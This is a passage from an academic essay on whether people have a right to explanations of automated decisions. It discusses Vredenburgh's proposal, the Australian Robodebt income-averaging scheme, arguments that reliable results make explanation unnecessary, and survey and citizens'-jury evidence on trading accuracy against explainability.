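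Vredenburgh settles on this modest content because of the cost test. A simple explanation may omit what mattered, and only experts can use a detailed one. Tailoring an explanation to each person would solve that problem, but decision-makers would have to collect much more data about people and document every decision in detail. She proposes instead that institutions publish high-level rules and that people get free access to experts who can help apply them. She points to an Indiana pilot programme that automated welfare eligibility decisions. Applicants received denial notices that cited a "failure to cooperate", and they could no longer phone a caseworker to find out which signature was missing. An adviser who sees hundreds of such notices can also spot a pattern of errors that no single applicant would recognise.

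If Vredenburgh is right, money spent on caseworkers and appeals may do more for people subject to automated decisions than money spent on tracing the computations inside a neural network. The technical work that matters most to them is finding a short rule that describes a complex model accurately enough to act on.

Explanations must still be quite faithful to the model. Vredenburgh says that false explanations are useless or harmful, because people who rely on them change their behaviour and do no better, but she allows rules that are only approximately true. Suppose the bank truthfully says that people with smaller debts are more likely to repay. The applicant pays off her debts, applies again and is refused again, because the model gives more weight to how often she has moved house. The bank's statement was true of borrowers but misled her about the model. General facts about what causes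 repayment are a good guide only if the model responds to those causes, and somebody has to check that it does.

If a model has no short rule that is accurate enough, Vredenburgh considers what the institution is distributing. Where the stakes are high and the decision imposes a harm or withholds something people are entitled to, the institution may not use an opaque procedure that leaves them unable to learn how to comply. Where it hands out a benefit, a more abstract explanation can be enough, provided that applicants are equally able to understand it. She treats credit as closer to an entitlement than a single job offer is, so a refused borrower has a stronger claim to a specific explanation than a rejected job applicant does. If the government required banks to use several different scoring models, each would matter less to a borrower's future, and she would need a personal explanation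 less.

Explanations that help people plan can also increase an institution's power over them. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency that uses an algorithm to tell parents what they must change to keep their child, such as arriving on time for appointments, starting mental health treatment or moving house. The parents learn how to keep their child, but they have little choice except to obey, and they cannot question whether the change has anything to do with the child's safety. This is a serious problem for counterfactual explanations, which give only what would have to be different for the decision to change. It is less serious for Vredenburgh's proposal because she also requires reasons for the rule, and parents and their advocates could dispute those reasons.

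### The Australian welfare debts

Vredenburgh's best example of what a general rule can do comes from Robodebt, the Australian welfare-debt scheme. Australia calculates many benefits each fortnight from what the recipient earned in that fortnight. The scheme compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with the annual earnings in their tax records. If the two did not match and the recipient did not explain the difference, the agency could spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Vredenburgh describes this as dividing by 24, but a year has 26 fortnights.

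Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, or A$26,000 in total. She then stops work and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting that she has no income. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight. This would create a debt if the full benefit were A$500 and the agency reduced it by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. These rates are invented to keep the sums simple.

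| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit the averaged figure would allow | Not claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

The agency would conclude that it had overpaid her by A$5,850 over her 13 fortnights on benefits, although she owes nothing. The annual total is right and she reported her income honestly, so she could check both without finding anything wrong. The only error is the assumption that she earned the same amount all year.

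Deanna Amato could see what was wrong with the Robodebt calculation once she knew the rule behind it. She had worked full-time for the first six months of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed Austudy, a student benefit. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* quotes her evidence that the mistake was obvious, because the agency had averaged her income over the whole year when she had claimed for only half of it. She brought a test case in 2019, and the government admitted that the scheme was unlawful. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that the law required the agency to consider what people had actually earned in each fortnight.

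A one-sentence description of the method was enough for Amato and the woman in the example, as we would expect from Vredenburgh's account of the right. Neither would have needed a record of how the computer processed her file. The description also helped everyone else with irregular earnings. According to The Conversation, fewer than 3% of people on youth payments who had any income earned a stable amount throughout the year, and the figure was no higher than 10% for any payment examined.

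Those figures also suggest that an auditor with access to income records could have discovered that averaging was unsuitable for almost everyone, without any recipient asking for an explanation. And knowing the rule did not give people the power to end it. According to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government went on raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. Vredenburgh concedes that an explanation cannot overturn a decision if there is no appeals process, so she treats the right to an explanation as one of several protections that depend on each other. Robodebt's faulty step was a division that anyone could do by hand, so the case provides little evidence about whether institutions can describe an inscrutable model equally well.

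### Whether other protections would work better

Karlan and Kugelberg's doubts about a right to explanation cover both particular bureaucratic decisions and the whole system behind them. Robodebt can illustrate their claim that other measures may secure the same benefits better. A rule forbidding the agency from issuing a debt without proof of fortnightly earnings would have protected even people who never read their letters, whereas an explanation helped only those who acted on it.

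They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision about an individual, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Buijsman gives reasons to take these cases more seriously. Publishing a system's goals, error rates and biases lets people object to the system as a whole, but a system that is acceptable overall can still misjudge one person. She may agree with all the facts in her file but dispute what the institution inferred from them, and no audit of average performance will show her what that inference was.

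It is hard to establish how often unexplained decisions hide errors, because institutions that give no reasons leave no record of the errors that giving reasons would have uncovered. Even if such errors are rare, people may still have a right to explanations. If the police almost never detained the wrong person, everyone in custody should still be able to ask a court to review their detention. The case for such a right depends on how bad the rare mistake is and how much the safeguard costs. Explaining every decision to everyone would be expensive, but institutions could provide most of what Vredenburgh asks for by publishing their rules once and helping individuals who request it. Karlan and Kugelberg's objection therefore weakens the case for a right to an automatic explanation of each decision more than the case for a right to know the rules and get help using them.

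### Whether an AI system has reasons to give

Taylor thinks that an explanation of a refusal should identify a difference-maker, a factor without which the decision would have gone the other way. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage and says that the applicant's short borrowing history made the difference. She may reasonably ask why it mattered. If a long history shows that someone handles credit responsibly, the rule seems defensible. If the bank favors long histories only because richer people tend to have them, the rule may entrench existing inequality. To judge whether the bank treated her fairly, she needs to know why it used this factor, and Taylor doubts that a machine can supply that reason.

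Graff (2025) examines this doubt in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*. Philosophers disagree about what it is to explain an action by the agent's reasons. Some hold that the reasons are states or dispositions of the agent that lead it to act. Graff argues that it is unclear how an opaque model's internal states could amount to regarding something as favouring a decision. Others hold that a reason explanation shows why the decision looked sensible from the decider's perspective. That requires a decider with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and Graff sees no such decider in these models. He concludes that the outputs of explanation methods are better understood as causal explanations, and that presenting them as reasons may lead people to rely on them too much.

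Vredenburgh can accept all of this. The right she defends covers causal explanations and the reasons that justify a rule, and she says that people do not usually need to know a decision-maker's actual motives to hold it to account. In the mortgage case, the model does not need to have a reason because the bank can supply one. Its staff can investigate whether a short history predicts default among people of similar wealth, decide whether the factor is fair to use, and defend that decision to the applicant.

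Some dispute whether this is enough for the person who uses the model's advice. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a loan officer can be properly responsible for her decision only if she has an explanation of the system's recommendation, and that explanations giving the system's reasons often serve this purpose best. If Graff is right, no method can give her the system's reasons. She could still learn which factors drove the recommendation and consider whether they are good grounds for refusing. She would then have her own reasons to give the applicant.

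Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that justification should replace explanation. They reason that an effective explanation must give the motives behind a decision, which current methods cannot do, while a justification needs only good reasons for the decision. On their view, a justifiable model can be trustworthy even if nobody can explain it. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, also emphasise justification, arguing that people who want to contest a decision need to know its rationale as well as how the system works.

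Robodebt shows why people affected by a decision may need both a justification for it and an explanation of how it was made. Officials could have justified comparing benefit claims with tax records, since governments ought to recover overpayments. But the calculation was wrong, and a person who heard only the justification would not have known to check it. Babic and colleagues could reply that a scheme that produced so many false debts was never justifiable. That seems right, but recipients still needed some account of the method to show that their own debts were false.

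Taylor also objects that, whether or not machines have reasons, it may be impossible to identify difference-makers reliably in a highly complex model. In that case, nobody can provide even the causal part of the explanation. Vredenburgh is much more optimistic, and describes explanations of algorithms as possible and cheap. Whether she is right depends on the fidelity of the available methods, and could vary between models. If she is wrong, her argument still holds, but institutions would have to give up opaque models for high-stakes decisions about harms and entitlements.

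Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a lending model consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to object, however the model works internally. This approach suits complaints about discrimination and wider social harm, where the evidence lies in patterns across many people. It is less clear how the approach would help someone who wants to know how to qualify for a loan. Taylor admits that a full proposal would still have to show how information about outcomes could protect individual autonomy.

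### When explanations reduce accuracy

In 2026 Cordasco and Véliz challenged the idea that people's need to advocate for themselves supports a general right to explanation. They argue that an explanation helps people defend their interests only if it is reliable, meaning it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning others can check it independently. In some settings, decision-makers can meet both conditions only by making worse decisions. This happens when nobody can list the criteria for a good decision in advance and the decider has to discover them, whether the decider is a person or an AI system.

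The law tells a welfare office which facts determine a benefit, so an official can give grounds for her decision that anyone can check, without making the decision less accurate. A publisher choosing among first novels has no such rules. An experienced editor may recognise a promising manuscript from a combination of features that she couldn't fully describe. If she had to give every rejected author reasons that outsiders could verify, she would be pushed towards grounds that are easy to document, such as length or genre, and would probably choose less well. A similar requirement could make a model less accurate if it works by finding subtle combinations of features in data.

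Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right by itself. When institutions owe a full explanation, the duty comes from legality, fairness or trust. On that view, the welfare agency owed people an explanation of its averaging because the law set the method and officials had to show they were following it. A recipient would have been entitled to that explanation whether or not she planned to use it.

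Vredenburgh's modest proposal avoids part of the problem by letting the bank keep its complex model for making decisions and use a simpler rule to explain them. But a simpler rule is likely to be less reliable, and reliability is one of Cordasco and Véliz's conditions. Instead of trading accuracy against explanation, the bank would then be trading accuracy against honesty about what the model does. Vredenburgh's test for acceptable burdens gives a better answer, because it allows a right to impose some burdens as long as nobody could reasonably reject them. Slightly less accurate lending might be acceptable so that borrowers can plan their lives, but a less accurate cancer diagnosis would not be.

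The size of the sacrifice is an empirical question. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear inverse relationship between accuracy and measures of explainability, so the sacrifice may often be small. Such studies cannot show that it is small everywhere, and Cordasco and Véliz make their claim only about decisions with open-ended criteria. Lending is somewhere in between, because everyone agrees on what counts as repaying a loan but banks have to discover what predicts repayment.

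The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because Vredenburgh's argument already depends largely on fairness. She holds that self-advocacy matters because institutions cannot be legitimate or fair without it. The two positions differ most over private decisions with open-ended criteria. Vredenburgh would still ask for an explanation of these decisions if people could not avoid the institution and the stakes were high, while Cordasco and Véliz would want a specific ground in law, fairness or trust.

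### Whether machines are a special case

Some philosophers who support a right to explanation defend what they call the symmetry thesis, which holds that whether a decision calls for explanation depends on the kind of decision and how it is justified, not on whether a person or a computer made it. People happily let software choose their route or their next song without explanation. A patient whose overworked doctor calls to say she needs heart surgery, but doesn't explain why, has as much reason to complain as one who gets the same news from a computer.

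Those who hold this view also argue that a computer never decides alone. People chose the training data, set the thresholds and bought the system, and each of them can answer for their part. On this view, the right to an explanation protects a person's ability to form plans and act on her own reasons. She has a claim to an explanation when a decision affects something central to her life and another person or organisation is responsible for her not understanding that decision.

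This objection applies to a special right against algorithms, which Vredenburgh does not propose. She says that bureaucracies can be opaque in much the same way. The court in Kafka's *The Trial*, for example, keeps its defendant ignorant. Holding people and algorithms to the same standard also helps answer Taylor's complaint that explaining automated decisions would require far more scrutiny than anyone applied to bank managers. If managers made life-changing decisions that nobody could question, perhaps they received too little scrutiny. Vredenburgh adds that employers and public agencies already have to give reasons in many situations, which suggests that the burden is bearable.

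Automation may still make the claim more urgent in practice. A loan officer who tells an applicant that she refuses anyone with recent missed payments has committed herself to some extent, so she has a motive to treat the next applicant the same way. A post hoc explanation of a model's output has no such effect on later outputs. Scale also matters, because an applicant whom one manager misjudges can try a different bank, but if most banks buy the same score, she will face the same mistake at each of them. A human rulebook shared by every bank would have the same effect, so her stronger claim comes from the lack of alternatives.

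## Arguments that reliable results are enough

Several philosophers, most of them writing about medicine, argue that people may rely on an AI system whose outputs nobody can explain, as long as its results are good enough. Buijsman connects their reasoning to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, under which a procedure such as a criminal trial is just if it reaches the right outcome often enough. By that standard, someone who is refused a loan or misdiagnosed can complain that the system errs too often, but not merely that nobody can explain its outputs.

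### Treatments that worked before anyone understood them

The philosopher Alex London, whose argument Buijsman describes, points out that doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have long used lithium to stabilise mood without a settled account of how it works. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is this patchy, careful testing is a better guide than a convincing explanation. If a hospital chooses a readable model that misses more tumours than an opaque one, its patients' health suffers.

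This is a good argument against accepting explanations in place of tests. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that hospitals can test a model thoroughly and also ask for an explanation. They also question the comparison with drugs. Hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because the operator has to know how the machine can fail. Doctors who prescribe a drug without knowing how it works would still be better off knowing.

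London's conclusion also applies only to fields where people know little about underlying causes. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts can explain why a bridge will hold. His argument would not help a welfare agency that could not explain a debt, since the law sets the criteria for owing one.

### What counts as a sign of reliability

A hospital that relies on results needs to know when a record of success is good enough. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, answer with a theory called computational reliabilism. In their example, a hospital uses an opaque program to calculate chemotherapy doses. Staff are entitled to believe that a dose is right if the program is a reliable process, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. They do not need to know how it arrived at the number. The theory's formal statement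 compares two probabilities:

P(next results are trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next results are trustworthy, given that earlier ones came from an unreliable process by luck)

The inequality doesn't tell the hospital which kind of process it has. For that, Durán and Jongsma take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Verification and validation. Developers compare the program's solutions with known solutions, and its outputs with experimental data.
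- Robustness analysis. Researchers check whether a result reflects the core features of the model or is a by-product of its simplifications.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, which draws on established methods of designing, coding and running such programs.
- Expert knowledge. Specialists evaluate the system and its results.

These signs require much more than a high test score. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on test data, but it would not count as reliable, because experts have good reason to deny that the shape of a face indicates criminality. The experts only need to know the program's input to object. But if a lending model uses hundreds of inputs, they would have to know which ones its scores depend on, so applying the expert test may itself require some interpretability.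 Durán and Jongsma partly concede this. They say their theory does not require transparency, but later suggest adding it to the signs of reliability and call it necessary, though not sufficient.

Their main argument against relying on transparency is that if a second program explains the first, doctors need a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a serious problem for post hoc methods, which produce most explanations of complex models, but not for a small decision tree, which needs no second program.

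Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a reliable output settles what to do. Suppose a program correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups would be putting safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of the case for reliabilism compelling, but still see reasons for fear because a justified belief doesn't necessarily justify an action. In the baby's case, doctors and parents can work out which action is justified by discussing risks and values, without an account of the program's calculations.

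### Reaching the same goals without interpretability

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, which they can reach in other ways. Buijsman describes how she treats three of these goals: justifying beliefs, preventing discrimination, and reconciling human judgements with a machine's. She too argues that reliability can justify beliefs, and she doubts that an account of how a network works would justify anything. In *Against Interpretability*, a summary of her paper, Pedeferri (2021) quotes her comparison with someone who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing.

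Krishnan is most persuasive on discrimination. A bank can compare its model's decisions across groups without looking inside it, and can use several known techniques to correct a bias. Outcome data can also help explain a disparity. Babic and colleagues give the example of a hospital that is short of flu treatments and gives them to the sickest patients. Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused. The White patients may be sicker, or the hospital's measure may be missing sickness in Black patients. Staff could find out which by checking how the refused patients fared. A bank has no such evidence about the people it refused. If its model relies on a feature that stands in for race, examining the model may reveal the problem when outcome data cannot.

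Krishnan has a weaker answer for what doctors should do when they disagree with the model. She suggests that they only need to know which features it considered. That would help a doctor who learned that the model had not seen the patient's latest scan. But if the doctor and the model used the same information, a list of features would not show which of them was right. Buijsman also notes that experiments with displays of feature importance have found little or no benefit.

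Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that decisions, rather than the systems that make them, need explaining. A neural network that sorts holiday photographs needs no explanation, however complex it is, whereas refusing a loan may require reasons even if a clerk made the decision without a computer. This is a useful correction to rules that apply to every AI system, but it does not permit a bank to use an opaque model for refusals, because somebody must still explain any refusal that needs an explanation.

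Robbins argues that people can judge an explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable, in which case they don't need machine learning. Babic and colleagues answer with the example of a law school that agrees to consider only college grades and admission test scores. The school may still not know how to weight the two to identify the most talented students, and it could use machine learning to find the weights. Because it already knows what should count, it could still judge the result.

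In a later paper, *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) identifies a limit to arguments from reliability by distinguishing outputs that people can check from outputs they can't. A biopsy can show whether a program was right to label a mole cancerous, but no test can show that a program picked the best candidate for a job. Even if the person hired does well, a rejected applicant might have done better, and reasonable employers disagree about what makes a candidate good. Without a way to count errors, nobody can establish that the hiring program is reliable. Robbins doesn't think post hoc explanations solve the problem, since judging one is like judging a translation from a language you cannot read. His argument suggests that employers should be wary of using opaque models to rank people at all.

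### Whether human experts are equally opaque

Supporters of opaque systems often add that human experts are no easier to explain. In one study, participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice, and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Supporters argue that if we accept explanations like these from people, we should accept equally rough ones from machines.

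Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies with evidence that people tend to stick to the reasons they give. When participants saw the same two faces again, they tended to choose the one they had defended. In another study, researchers tricked people into defending the opposite of their stated opinion on a policy. Many still held the new opinion a week later, especially those who had given reasons for it. Social pressure has a similar effect, because colleagues criticise a manager who rejects one applicant for inexperience and then ignores inexperience in the next.

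A post hoc explanation doesn't constrain a model's later decisions in this way. Suppose a program that predicts reoffending relies on ethnicity, but the explanation cites age because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation will stay false until a programmer corrects it, whereas a judge who cited age would tend to give age more weight in later cases. Designers could force the model to follow its explanations, but then the simple explanation would determine the decisions, making the complex model redundant.

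Peters's reply supports only part of what refused loan applicants want. If a loan officer sticks to the reasons she gives, applicants can use them to plan their next application. But the study of faces also shows that those reasons may not be why she made the original decision, which makes them a poor basis for contesting it. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and knows of no study that compares how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. Even if people and machines were equally opaque, that would show at most that a rough explanation is good enough, not that no explanation is needed.

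### The cost in accuracy

London's argument from harm to patients matters most if opaque models are more accurate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth and urged developers to build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Cinà and colleagues cite a model for predicting strokes that matched the most accurate machine learning methods while remaining as readable as the scoring systems doctors already used.

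Babic and colleagues also favour readable models where developers can build them, but say this is difficult for text and images, and that in some cases there may be no simple model that performs as well. The type of data helps explain why. Each entry in a loan file or a patient's record already means something, such as an income or a glucose level, and a few entries may carry most of the useful information. A pixel in a scan means nothing by itself, so a readable model would first have to turn millions of pixels into a short list of meaningful features, and there may be no known way to do that without losing information.

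The studies Buijsman cites, which found no clear trade-off, are consistent with readable models losing more accuracy on some tasks than on others. London's argument is therefore strongest in medical imaging and much weaker in lending. A bank can also measure the loss before choosing a model, by training a readable model and an opaque one on the same records and comparing them on cases that neither has seen. A bank that hasn't made the comparison has no basis for saying that a readable model would be too inaccurate.

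### Who certifies reliability when conditions change

Test results can mislead even when a model passes easily. Researchers once trained models on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The models learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true in the records only because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have endangered patients with asthma. Testing the models on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed this danger, because the same pattern would have appeared there.

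The researchers preferred a less accurate but readable model in which they could see and change the asthma rule. London, by contrast, thinks the prediction was right about patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed care. He would limit each system to the exact task for which trials have shown it works. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires someone to notice that the two tasks differ, which was easy to see with a readable model and would not have been visible from an accuracy score.

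Conditions also vary between places. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that the cancer program Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Certification at one hospital may therefore be little evidence of reliability at another. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote regards opacity in medical models as a problem to the extent that it threatens either generalisability (whether a model works outside the setting where it was developed) or good joint decisions by doctors and machines.

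London's answer to changing conditions is to test systems on varied data, compare them with standard care in trials, and keep auditing them after hospitals adopt them. Cinà and colleagues agree that trials are indispensable, but point out that they are slow and expensive, often study unrepresentative patients, and can quickly go out of date. Explanations can help between trials. If a doctor sees that a model has treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless, she can distrust that prediction and report a possible fault before enough patients are harmed for the fault to show in the statistics. Developers can also discard a clinically implausible model before paying to test it.

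Someone has to carry out the tests, and the public needs a reason to believe the results. Babic and colleagues observe that people trust medicines largely because of the institutions around them, and would stop trusting drug approvals if they thought the US Food and Drug Administration had no interest in patient safety. A bank that tests its own lending model and publishes only the accuracy figure gives applicants much weaker assurance than an independent regulator gives patients.

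### Accurate models and accurate decisions

Buijsman gives two reasons why a concern for outcomes often favours explanation. One is that a person usually makes the final decision in high-stakes settings, so the accuracy of the decisions can differ from the accuracy of the model. For a yes-or-no question, the number of correct decisions equals the number of correct outputs, plus the errors the person corrects, minus the correct outputs she overrides. The invented figures below show how the less accurate of two models could lead to better decisions.

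| Per 100 patients | Opaque model | Readable model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct outputs | 90 | 87 |
| Errors the doctor corrects | 5 | 6 |
| Correct outputs she wrongly overrides | 15 | 2 |
| Correct final decisions | 80 | 91 |

The doctor in this example overrides the opaque model too often because she can't tell when it is right. People can also defer to a model too much, as professional recruiters did in an experiment where the more accurate model led to worse decisions. Whether explanations help in practice is an empirical question, and Buijsman admits that the common methods have mostly failed to. He thinks they failed because they gave people little understanding of the model, and that better ones would help more. His prediction is plausible, but developers have yet to produce such explanations.

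Buijsman's other reason is that mistakes are harder to dispute and correct when a system is opaque. People can't dispute what a system inferred about them if nobody knows the inference. Computer scientists have proposed letting people suggest an alternative rule and testing it against the existing one. Buijsman thinks this could be useful but doubts it would work well with an opaque system, because nobody would know where the two rules differed or why the alternative was better. Developers also need to find out why a mistake happened to prevent similar ones. They can sometimes guess from a pattern in the outputs, but subtler faults are harder to diagnose that way.

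These considerations could lead to a ban on opaque AI in high-stakes decisions, since current methods can't properly explain such systems. Buijsman would instead change the system's job so that people can still explain the decision, and he gives three examples:

- A system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests but does not predict whether the patient has sepsis. Doctors then explain their diagnosis by the results of tests they understand.
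- In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either raised a concern, the woman went for further tests.
- A health insurer lets a model approve claims that score highly. An employee examines all the others without AI assistance, so every rejected claimant can get reasons from a person.

A bank could copy the insurer by letting an opaque model approve the safest applicants and having officers decide the rest under published criteria. Everyone the bank refused would receive a genuine reason. But the model would still influence decisions in ways nobody could explain. It might approve one of two borrowers with similar finances and send the other to a strict officer who refuses her. She could learn why the officer refused her, but not why the model sent her to an officer. Similarly, if the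 sepsis system never suggests a certain diagnosis, doctors may not order the test that would reveal it.

Keeping the model out of difficult applications also makes the bank's decisions less accurate if the model judges those applications better than the officers do. If the model had a perfect record, the officers could only add mistakes. Outcomes would then give no reason to keep the model out, so Buijsman's proposal would depend on the arguments from autonomy and legitimacy.

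### Justifiable models

Babic and colleagues prefer justification to explanation, arguing that understanding a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. They give the example of a perfectly transparent program for allocating donor organs. It uses sensible medical criteria but also lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car, so people who understood the program would trust it less.

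For Babic and colleagues, the important question is whether people can give an acceptable ethical justification for the benefits and harms of using a system. Suppose a patient asks why a program placed him so low in the queue for a kidney. The hospital should answer by discussing how badly he needs a transplant, how likely it is to succeed and how his case compares with others. It should also be able to show that the allocation respects other commitments, such as ignoring race. People have to do this moral reasoning themselves, and Babic and colleagues are sceptical of attempts to automate it.

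Babic and colleagues compare the process to an appeal in an American court, where the appeal judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and does not try to discover what actually led her to the decision. The comparison is helpful but incomplete. A trial judge has to write an opinion that others can examine, but an opaque model produces no such opinion, so the hospital would be writing reasons for a ranking that it did not make and does not understand. Babic and colleagues also make an exception for bribery, which an appeal court would want to know about however good the trial judge's written reasons were.

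Similarly, if the program put Tom low in the queue because of his race, a sound medical argument for the same position would not remedy that. To keep its commitment to ignoring race, the hospital has to find out whether the program uses race, either directly or through a correlated feature. Removing race from the inputs and comparing results across groups would provide some evidence, and knowing which features determined Tom's place would provide more.

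### Only a means, but sometimes a necessary one

People may need interpretability even if Krishnan is right that they want it only for the sake of other goals. To show that it is unnecessary, someone also has to show that another method achieves those goals at least as well, without unacceptable drawbacks. That claim is empirical, and its truth can vary between systems. It is most plausible for a tumour detector whose findings doctors confirm by biopsy and whose performance a regulator regularly audits. It is much less plausible for a program that ranks job applicants, or for a pneumonia model whose test data obscure the effect of treatment.

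People who value explanation only as a means therefore have reason to support interpretability research where testing is weakest. They can also accept explanations that leave out a lot. An account of the pneumonia model that revealed the asthma pattern would have been adequate even if it omitted most of the model's calculations. Missing that pattern would have made an account dangerous, even one that matched nearly all of the model's outputs.

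## What surveys and choice experiments show people want

If people value explanations only as a means, they should lose interest in an explanation that can no longer change anything. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested a similar prediction about having a say in a decision. An experimenter set a performance goal for undergraduates doing a task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the goal, some only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Students who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to affect the goal still judged it fairer than those who never spoke.

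The students' sense of control over the goal explained only part of this effect. They seem to have wanted a hearing partly to get a better goal and partly for another reason. According to the relational account of procedural justice, the other reason is that a hearing shows people their views count.

This design resembles the perfect-record case because it removes the practical benefit and looks at what remains. But it is only indirect evidence about explanation, because it concerns hearings. Lind and colleagues also found that students gave higher fairness ratings when they were given relevant information about the task, but that information might have helped them do the task. The stakes were also low. A cynical employer could use the same result to justify consulting staff after every decision and ignoring what they say.

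### Accuracy against explanation

Most people say they want AI systems to be explainable, even when the systems are accurate. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first, 170 Americans read about twenty real applications and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for each to be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 4; parole reviews got 5 and organising photographs got 2. Ratings did not differ significantly between systems that made decisions and systems that only advised a person. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave average ratings of about 3.7.

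People also cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or when an AI was rationing something scarce. To separate the two effects, the researchers showed 84 people different versions of the same cases, such as an AI that allocates vaccines. High stakes raised the average rating by 0.85 points and scarcity raised it by 0.49.

Another 261 Americans rated how much they cared about explanations for models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They cared only slightly less when the model was more accurate, and the average rating stayed above 3.7 even for the best one. If people wanted explanations only to catch errors, the drop should have been much larger. Nussberger and colleagues' conclusion that people value interpretability in its own right is still stronger than this result supports. A hiring model that is right 90% of the time gets one decision in ten wrong, which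 is reason enough to want an explanation. Rejected applicants could also use an explanation to prepare for their next application, however accurate the model was.

When participants had to choose between accuracy and explainability, they slightly preferred accuracy on average. They moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The average position was on the accuracy side, both for a group of 112 people and for a representative American sample of 1,344. The reported statistics imply that the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, which is small compared with how much people's answers varied.

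The slider also put explanation at a disadvantage, since an AI that is not at all accurate is useless however well people understand it. Nussberger and colleagues add that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it sound more important. High stakes and scarcity, which had made people want explanations more, also made them favour accuracy more, although these effects were extremely small in the larger sample. When a lot depends on a decision, people can want it explained and still care more that it is correct.

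A questionnaire about explainability can also exaggerate how much people think about it. Szafran and Bach (2024), in *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, analysed 3,697 answers to an open question about fairness in automated decisions. They sorted the answers into 23 categories, which they grouped into human elements in decision-making, shortcomings of the data, the social impact of AI and properties of AI. Ratings of explainability alone don't show how it ranks among these concerns.

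### Two citizens' juries

In a citizens' jury, members of the public spend several days hearing experts and discussing a policy question before they vote, whereas survey participants usually answer within minutes. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two such juries that met in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. The organisers chose jurors who broadly resembled the English population and paid each £500.

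The jurors compared three imaginary systems. An expert system was less accurate than a human expert but explained its decisions fully. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was as accurate as the expert and gave partial explanations. A deep learning system was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanations. The jurors voted on which system to use for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, recruiting staff and making decisions in criminal justice.

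| Number of jurors, out of 36 | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chose full explanation, lowest accuracy | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Chose partial explanation, expert accuracy | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Chose no explanation, highest accuracy | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| Called an explanation very or fairly important for the individual | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |

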